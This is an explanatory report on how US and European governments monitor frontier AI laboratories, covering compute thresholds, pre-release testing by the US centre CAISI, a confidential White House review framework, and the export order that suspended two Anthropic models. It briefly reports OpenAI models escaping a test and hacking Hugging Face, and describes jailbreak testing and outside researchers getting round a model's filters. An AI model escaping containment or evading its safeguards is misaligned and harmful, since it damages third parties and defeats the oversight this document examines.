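# Government monitoring of leading AI laboratories in the US and Europe

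## What does it mean for a government to monitor an AI laboratory?

Government monitoring of AI laboratories means that public bodies try to find out what the leading laboratories are building and how dangerous it might be, and intervene where the law allows. The most capable AI models at any given time are called frontier models, and a handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

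As of early December 2026, some governments monitor AI laboratories more closely than others. The US federal government relies mostly on agreements with the companies and on pressure. California requires laboratories to report certain things, and New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws. The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2026, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to enforce the EU AI Act against these companies. The United Kingdom tests models by agreement with the companies and has no statute that requires it.

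### What there is to see inside a laboratory

A laboratory's main product is a very large file of numbers, the model weights. To make it, engineers pass text and other data through thousands of chips for weeks or months. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and engineers track its errors with a figure called loss. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, while the second stage teaches it skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A laboratory therefore has a fair idea of how capable a model will be well before anyone outside has heard of it. A government that wanted early warning would ask when training runs start, how big they are, and what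 the company expects them to produce.

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it, and can try to remove its safeguards, which are the training and filters that make it refuse dangerous requests. A laboratory's computer security therefore matters to governments as well as to its shareholders.

The laboratory then tests the model before releasing it, a step called pre-deployment evaluation. It may check whether the model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a network, and whether a determined user can get around the safeguards. The laboratory normally chooses the tests and decides how much of the results to publish.

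Laboratories often have their own staff use a new model before they offer it to customers, and some models never reach customers at all. This internal deployment matters for monitoring because the model may write the company's code, run its experiments and help build its own successor, with access to systems that no customer would get. A rule that begins to apply on the day of release does not cover internal deployment before then, or models that are never released.

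Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI laboratories. It gives figures on how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides up its computing power. The figures are useful, though the company chose and measured them itself.

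METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is one of the few published accounts of the inside of an AI laboratory by an outside organization. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had unusual access to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that the material could help competitors. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings relied on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that the evidence exists and roughly what kind it is, but they have to trust METR about the rest.

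Governments can also monitor incidents. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen a safety law it had opposed. Reporting laws don't necessarily fit a case like this, which began in testing before any release and harmed a third party. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, even the European duty to report has important limits, and similar incidents could go unreported unless regulators interpret the Act in light of its purpose.

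### Five rungs of monitoring

"Monitoring" can mean anything from reading a company's web page to switching off its model. This section separates five activities, each of which requires more of the laboratory than the one before.

1. Receiving reports. The laboratory writes and the government reads. Under California's law, known as SB 53, large laboratories must publish how they manage severe risks and must tell the state about serious safety incidents.

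2. Demanding documents. Here an official chooses what to read. The EU's AI Office can require a company to hand over the technical documentation of a model, including parts that the company would never have volunteered.

3. Testing a model. Government staff try the model themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does this, for instance by checking whether a model will help with a cyberattack. Testers may have black-box access, which means they send inputs and read outputs, or white-box access, which also shows them the weights or internal workings.

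4. Placing inspectors on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, where they watch the work and talk to the operators day by day. AI laboratories have no equivalent as of early December 2026. The nearest thing is private: Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors. They will be there by invitation.

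5. Ordering a change or a halt. The AI Office can require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. California may want something quicker. Recommendations announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include a power for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. In November 2026 this was a proposal and not yet law.

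Governments don't climb the ladder in order. UK AISI tests models but has no statutory power to demand documents or stop a release. A government could also have the power to halt models but no staff able to tell which ones to halt. The ladder also doesn't show whether the laboratory has a choice, which often matters most. A voluntary test can be as thorough as a compulsory one, but the company can refuse it.

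Most US state law in this area relies on company reports. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, describes the statutes of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) presents California's SB 53 as an answer to the dilemma that legislatures may lock in bad rules if they act early and leave the public exposed if they wait. The law lets companies design their own precautions, because they hold most of the expertise, but makes them disclose the evidence. Public bodies are then supposed to verify the companies' statements. Verification is the harder part, and *Trust but Verify* says that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

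### Why laws count computation

Legislatures don't want to inspect every firm that trains a small model, so these duties usually apply only above a compute threshold, a set number of arithmetic operations used in training. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", its category for the heaviest duties, once training has used more than 10^25 operations. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26. Running at about 40% of their top speed, 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about two weeks to perform 10^25 operations and about five months to perform 10^26.

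Legislators care most about what a model can do, but nobody can measure that before the model exists. Computation is easier to measure because a company plans it in advance and can count it from chips and hours, and buying more of it has generally led to more capable models. A threshold based on computation also leaves nearly all companies unaffected. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies could carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year, so such a rule puts little burden on the rest of the industry.

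The weakness of computation thresholds is that researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computation. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. That range is huge, but even the lowest rate is a problem for a threshold fixed in statute. Suppose a dangerous ability required 10^26 operations in October 2023. At the slowest rate, it would require about 4 × 10^24 operations three years later, which is below both the EU's and California's thresholds. At the fastest rate, it would fall below both within a year.

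Companies can also add ability in ways that the count barely registers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) goes through several:

- A model can do more computation while it answers a question, by reasoning at length or by producing many attempts and keeping the best. This changes what it can do without any further training.
- In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one and gets comparable abilities for far less computation.
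- Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a special task, typically takes under 1% of the computation that pretraining took.

*Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold regimes and finds that all of them count the computation used to train a model, but none attaches a duty to the computation used to run it. This looks like the largest gap in current law. The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Defenders of thresholds mostly accept the facts behind this criticism, but conclude that a threshold is a workable first filter as long as regulators also test models' abilities and monitor them after release.

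Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on December 4, 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, and in many cases considerably fewer. These included some models that advanced the frontier. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points to a clarification on X that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so Anthropic did not get below 10^26 by leaving out the second stage of training. Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. If that is right, most of Anthropic's 2026 models used at most five times as much training computation as GPT-4, though they can do far more.

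In California, a company that has trained even one model above 10^26 operations still falls under the law. Kaplan's word "most" leaves room for such a model, and another LessWrong user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models being above the threshold. But any duty that attaches to an individual model above 10^26 would not apply to most of Anthropic's releases that year. The EU is better placed to cover them because its threshold is lower and the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds. Kaplan's wording does not settle whether some of the Claude models also fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25.

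Kaplan added that public estimates of Claude's training computation had typically been too high. This may matter more for monitoring than the figure itself, because it means that outsiders, who have to guess from chip purchases and prices, cannot reliably tell whether a model is above the threshold. The regulator has to rely on the laboratory to report this or demand the records.

No measure is ready to replace training compute. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures something about the model itself and not only the money spent on it. Kaplan welcomed the idea but listed drawbacks, including that pretraining loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the source of much of current models' ability. Kaplan also still called computation "perhaps the most important resource"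 for AI research, which suggests that a company's total stock of chips could remain worth monitoring even where the compute used to train any single model is not very informative.

### From promises to a reporting duty, and back

The first US arrangement was a set of promises that seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made to the White House in July 2023. They agreed to have their models tested inside and outside the company before release, share information about risks with governments, and protect unreleased model weights. Eight more companies signed up in September. The commitments did not provide for an inspector or penalties, and each company decided for itself how much testing was enough.

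President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, required any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the protection of the weights and the results of its safety tests. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those as well. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The requirements were limited to reporting, and the order gave officials no right to test a model themselves, enter a laboratory or stop a release. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when the administration left office.

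Government testing of models began separately. On November 1 and 2, 2023, the UK hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including China, and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Several governments and leading laboratories also agreed there that states should take part in testing models before and after release. The UK and the US each set up an AI Safety Institute to do this, and in August 2024 the US institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, and three days later told officials to find and undo any measures taken under it that hindered American dominance in AI. The revocation ended the compulsory reports, but the voluntary testing agreements remained in place. The institute also continued, and the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards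 and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

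## What does the US government's AI testing centre get to see?

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and technical standards for industry. NIST is not a regulator, and CAISI has no statutory power to make a laboratory hand over a model, answer questions or postpone a release. It depends on what companies agree to give it. They have agreed to extensive access, including to unreleased models with some safeguards switched off. The public sees only a small part of what CAISI finds.

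### A new name and a new mission

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took the word "safety" out of the centre's name in June 2025, he promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". This exaggerated the change, since the old institute had no power to limit anyone either. He gave CAISI the job of evaluating and enhancing American innovation in AI while keeping commercial systems secure, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the centre was at first expected to turn from safety to acceleration, but it went on testing models.

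By October 2026 the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), so the name doesn't mean that the centre tests only future, superhuman systems.

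CAISI's leadership has changed even faster than its name. In April 2026 the administration reportedly pushed out a new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, found no public explanation for Fall's resignation. In early November the head of NIST was also serving as CAISI's acting director. This turnover probably matters more at CAISI than it would at an agency with statutory powers, because companies that share unreleased models voluntarily have to trust the people who receive them.

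### What the companies agreed to

The 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. The five companies with agreements did not include Meta.

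NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* is the main public description of the terms. The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after their public release and do research with the companies. They also allow testing in classified environments, which matters because a serious test of whether a model can help with a nuclear weapon, for example, may need secret questions and answers.

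Specialists from elsewhere in government can take part in the tests. They also give regular feedback through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that CAISI convenes. The taskforce gives the centre access to outside experts, since it is too small to employ its own for every kind of weapon.

Developers also "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. If a tester asks an ordinary commercial model to write an attack on a piece of software and it refuses, the refusal shows that the safeguards worked that time, but not whether the model could have written the attack. That ability matters if someone later gets round the safeguards.

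By May 5, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. This appears to be the latest public count, and it does not separate American models from foreign ones or long investigations from quick checks.

NIST announced all this in a short press release and left out much that an outsider would want to know:

- how long before a release CAISI gets a model, and whether a company must submit every frontier model or may choose
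- whether testers ever get white-box access
- whether the agreements cover models that a laboratory uses only internally
- what happens after a bad result

The release says only that the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that CAISI reports a problem and the company decides what to do about it. Nothing in the release obliges a company to fix the problem, delay the model or warn the public. Companies may well respond anyway, since ignoring a government warning about a dangerous model would be risky for them, but outsiders can't check how often they do.

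### One evaluation, step by step

CAISI has published much more about how it tests. One of its fullest recent accounts is NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights.

CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on rented servers, so Z.ai had no part in the test. It used a compressed version of the model because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to customers. To check the set-up, the testers repeated two of Z.ai's published tests and got matching results.

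CAISI then chose models for comparison, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, which it reached through cloud services. For this evaluation, it had the weights of the Chinese model but only black-box access to the American ones. The American models had their filters off but kept the refusals built in by training, so even these scores may understate what the models could do.

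The ability tests covered hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. ExploitBench was the most relevant to national security. Carnegie Mellon researchers developed it from 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has 300 messages to build the most powerful attack it can. The score is the share of 16 milestones the model reaches, which range from crashing the program to running any code the attacker likes.

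CAISI built the PortBench benchmark and keeps it private. In each task, a model must rewrite a working program in a different programming language, and hidden tests check the result. Because the tasks are not public, a developer can't train a model on them, deliberately or by accident.

These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
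|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 21.4 | not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench (software, private) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software, public) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100 | 99.5 |

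The models' scores barely differ in the science and mathematics rows, since all of them get nearly everything right. The gaps are much larger on the hacking tests and the private software test. Z.ai had placed its model roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

CAISI combines the tests into one figure using item response theory, a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is 1/(1 + e^(δ − θ)), which is one half when ability equals difficulty and rises towards 1 as ability increases. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then rescales them so that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task.

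NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, gives GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260 points and DeepSeek's model 800. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task, so it should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time. A drawback of the method is that a single score hides how uneven a model's abilities are. CAISI partly addresses this by fitting a separate scale for hacking.

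GLM-5.2 scored level with GPT-5.2 on the combined scale. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 about six months earlier, in December 2025. At hacking, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released.

In the last part of the evaluation, CAISI tested safeguards, using the American models as the public gets them, with their filters on. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers added a "jailbreak", wording meant to trick a model into complying. But it never refused any of ten ExploitBench tasks, which didn't state a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions much more often than the American models did. The testers used only prompts, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its refusals altogether, so CAISI treats the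 results as a lower bound on how easy misuse would be.

CAISI's testing is careful, and more than once it has shown that developers overstated their models' performance. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about two months behind the leading American models, whereas CAISI's put it about eight months behind. CAISI says that it committed to its set of tests in advance and did not choose them for their results. This addresses the suspicion that a US agency would pick tests that make Chinese models look weak, although readers can't inspect the private tests.

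Small differences in scores still deserve caution. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, compared with 21.4% in the earlier report. For the new assessment, CAISI and its British counterpart tested another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, in July 2026. They had it attempt a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so finishing the attack shows that a model can attack small, badly protected systems on its own, but is weaker evidence that it can attack well-defended ones.

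### What CAISI publishes and what it keeps back

The model evaluations that CAISI has published since its renaming in 2025 concern Chinese open-weight models. They include NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* and *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, both from 2025. CAISI can download these models like anyone else, so it needs no agreement with a laboratory to test them. The agreements matter for American models, but the public sees its results on American models mainly as comparison columns in reports about Chinese ones.

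Even the comparisons with American models have become less informative. The report on GLM-5.2 gave a score for each American model by name. The Kimi K3 assessment uses the "most cyber-capable" American models but does not name them. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives their average on the exploit test as 76.2%, against 32.2% for Kimi K3. That average is well above the 57.2% scored by Mythos Preview, the best model in the earlier report, but readers can't tell which laboratory's model accounts for the rise.

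In June 2026 the administration told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while officials implemented Executive Order 14409, which covers early review of models with strong cyber abilities. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to unnamed sources in *The Wall Street Journal*. In a letter that same month, Republican senator Ted Budd called for more research by CAISI, arguing that it helps America compete in AI (Budd, 2026). He sent copies to Lutnick and the White House chief of staff, among others.

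The pause was not complete. The reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out afterwards, and NIST's list of the centre's publications has an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on August 14. The newer items on the list are guidance. One sets out how to prepare for incidents while training and evaluating AI. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on a draft about measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using a model, until February 22, 2027. The Associated Press's statement on November 8 that the centre had stopped publishing its research therefore seems about right for evaluations of new models, but was too sweeping for its work as a whole. Members of Congress had been asking since August why the reports had stopped.

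### The dispute over White House control

According to the same ABC News story, two former government officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics worry that this could politicise judgments on matters such as cybersecurity and bioweapons, and that the White House might soften or suppress findings that the technology industry disliked. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence, and perhaps more money.

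The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about the centre. It replied with a statement that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force", had commissioned his science advisers to report on risks, and would keep the United States in the lead.

A White House official had been more direct a month earlier, saying that coordination with the Commerce Department had gone badly, so the centre's leaders needed to be nearer to the people making decisions about AI. The official was explaining a reported plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, which Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays from the news site The Information. The three would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help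 manage the centre about six months before.

The two accounts differ in detail and both rely on unnamed officials, but together they make it fairly likely that the White House has taken closer control of the centre. The centre was never independent of the president in the way a court is, although the Associated Press calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department. Its parent department answers to the White House, and its testing role rests on agreements and instructions that an administration can change. Under closer control, its technical staff could lose the freedom to reach a finding and report it unchanged. Neither account gives an example of an altered finding, but people outside government would have little chance of noticing one because the results on American models are mostly unpublished.

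## What can US federal agencies compel a laboratory to do?

As of early December 2026, no federal statute requires a laboratory to submit a model to the government before releasing it, and CAISI can test only what companies agree to share. But federal agencies can pressure laboratories in other ways. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary review of the models that are best at hacking. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to make Anthropic withdraw its two newest models, which has given laboratories reason to doubt that the review is voluntary. Several older laws also let officials or Congress demand information, though Congress wrote none of them with AI models in mind.

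### The review in Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, 2026. Section 3 directs several departments to develop a classified set of tests that measure how well a model can hack, and to decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, then decides whether a particular model qualifies, after consulting White House advisers and the government's cybersecurity agency.

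A developer may ask whether a model it is building meets the definition. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to "other trusted partners", which it picks together with the government. Giving partners early access is meant to let organisations such as power companies and banks use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have anything as good. Release to the public may come later still.

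The order then states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer was partly redundant, because the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without invoking an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress, as an article on Just Security, a law and policy site, points out. Trump's order names no particular statute, whereas President Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act for its compulsory reports.

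In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, said the review could fail if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow, or if the review was too short to find the risks. It also warned that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models would be an attractive target for hackers.

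The wording leaves two other gaps. The benchmark measures hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. And because the 30 days count back from a planned release, a laboratory could use a model internally for months before the government saw it.

### What has leaked about the framework

Officials had until August 1 to turn this outline into a working arrangement with the companies. They finished on time, but the White House decided not to publish the result. On August 4 its staff showed invited companies the final text but did not let them scan or photograph it, so participants have largely had to rely on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark but did not require the framework to be classified. A White House official told Axios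 that the government would not "broadcast" something just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

Most of what outsiders know about the contents comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives these details:

- A covered model is closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights, has state-of-the-art abilities and poses national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risks".
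- Open-weight models are outside the framework, which also states that nothing in it restricts them once they are out.
- During the review, the models stay in high-security environments, few employees can use them, and detailed logs show who did.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, and no single office is in charge.
- The government encouraged companies to submit versions close to the ones they plan to release, and not early ones.

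Testing a nearly finished model makes sense for learning what the public is about to get, since the safeguards may change until late in development, but it is less useful as early warning. Excluding open-weight models is harder to defend on security grounds. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so a review could prevent misuse only before release.

The framework also has no process for companies to publicly report incidents that their models cause before release. OpenAI's models had recently caused such an incident by hacking Hugging Face.

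Protect Democracy, a non-profit that litigates against what it sees as abuses of executive power, has tried to get the text through the courts. It requested the records under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on September 1. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), it objects that the administration has not disclosed the framework's legal basis or the companies involved. The parties reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

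The refusal was still informative, because the government had to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list, which came with a letter dated October 30 and covers 30 records totaling 60 pages. One record is the seven-page framework, dated July 31. Another is a draft executive order from May, the only record about legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI laboratories, sent between June 25 and September 17, that identify the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release. So officials were clearing lists of customers five weeks before they finished the framework.

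The government's first ground for secrecy was that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It invoked an exemption that protects classified information. That seems inconsistent with the official's remark in August, unless someone classified the framework afterwards. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal as of early November.

### The order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

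Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, a week after Trump signed the executive order. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. Anthropic offered Fable to everyone, with filters meant to block help with hacking, and gave Mythos to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and rents it computing power, found a way around Fable's filters. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off both models from every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter did not bar American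 users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

Accounts of what happened before the letter differ. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that Anthropic had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying that the technique made a "cyber weapon" usable. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official accused the company of "recklessness", and several people said the government had warned Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the new executive order. A source close to Anthropic replied that officials had phoned without giving details and asked the company to take Fable down within 90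 minutes, and that it never refused to fix anything.

They also disagreed about how serious the flaw was. According to Fox Business, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day as the order, says the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

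Anthropic later tested this claim by giving the same tasks to other models. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

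The public evidence on the technical question favours Anthropic. Much of it comes from Anthropic, but the think tank R Street quotes a cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings and thought Amazon's team had asked only what "normal defenders" would ask. The government published no technical evidence of its own in June.

The case for acting anyway is that officials could not be sure on June 12 how far the technique went. The export lawyer Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the view that if a flaw might give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later. This is a reasonable argument for a pause of a few days, but a weaker one for an order that lasted more than two weeks, because testers could have quickly repeated Amazon's experiment on other models.

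Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of American organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again. The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1.

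Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes these terms, which come from a letter seen by Reuters.

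Anthropic also published commitments. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it promised to give the government expanded early access to the models and their safeguards, and to have its own staff work alongside government testers. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious ways around its safeguards and to set aside computing power for government tests. Some of this was not new, since Anthropic had worked with the government on testing for nearly two years. The Commerce Department had no power to demand early access to a model, but it received a fuller promise of access after it used its authority to stop one.

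### What export law allows

The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations under it, which restrict sending sensitive goods, software and technical knowledge abroad. The restrictions can also apply inside the United States, where a company that reveals controlled technology to a foreigner may be making a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

The department can also act very fast by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which requires it to get a licence for a particular transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation, and the letter is normally confidential. Officials had often used such letters to stop companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. But a letter covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations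 Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Rozenshtein, a law professor, says the government had also never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

Whether the law reaches this far depends on whether someone who uses a model over the internet receives an export. The question is easier for the weights, which are technology in the ordinary sense. An employee who can copy them has received technology. A customer sends a question to Anthropic's servers and gets an answer back, but never gets the weights.

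Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that access to a model counts as an export. In 2016 the Commerce Department explained that potential access to technology is not enough to count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The department could answer that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation. But people can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the rules on deemed exports still exempt finished programs.

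Another theory is that the model's answers are the export. If a model tells a foreign user how to build a controlled hacking tool, the answer might be controlled technology. Rozenshtein regards this theory as arguable. It would support blocking certain answers, but it would justify a ban on all use only if Anthropic's filters did not work, which was what the two sides disagreed about.

The two provisions cited in the letter give the government little support. The first covers military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter also applied to Canadians and Germans, and it did not explain what military-intelligence use it was meant to prevent. The second, on interim controls for emerging technologies essential to national security, fits better but still requires an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed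 a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law did not traditionally cover remote access.

The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in federal court on June 23. The government lifted the controls a week later, which made the case much less urgent. Anthropic, which had the most at stake, complied and negotiated instead of suing. That was probably sensible, since a lawsuit could have taken months and the 2018 act exempts most export decisions from the usual rules for challenging agencies in court.

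Export law also has no standard for a model's safety or safeguards, and no procedure for weighing test results, because Congress designed it to control who receives a technology. A laboratory that could verify its users' nationality might comply with the same letter and still serve every American, including any who wanted to misuse the model.

### GPT-5.6 and the argument about licensing

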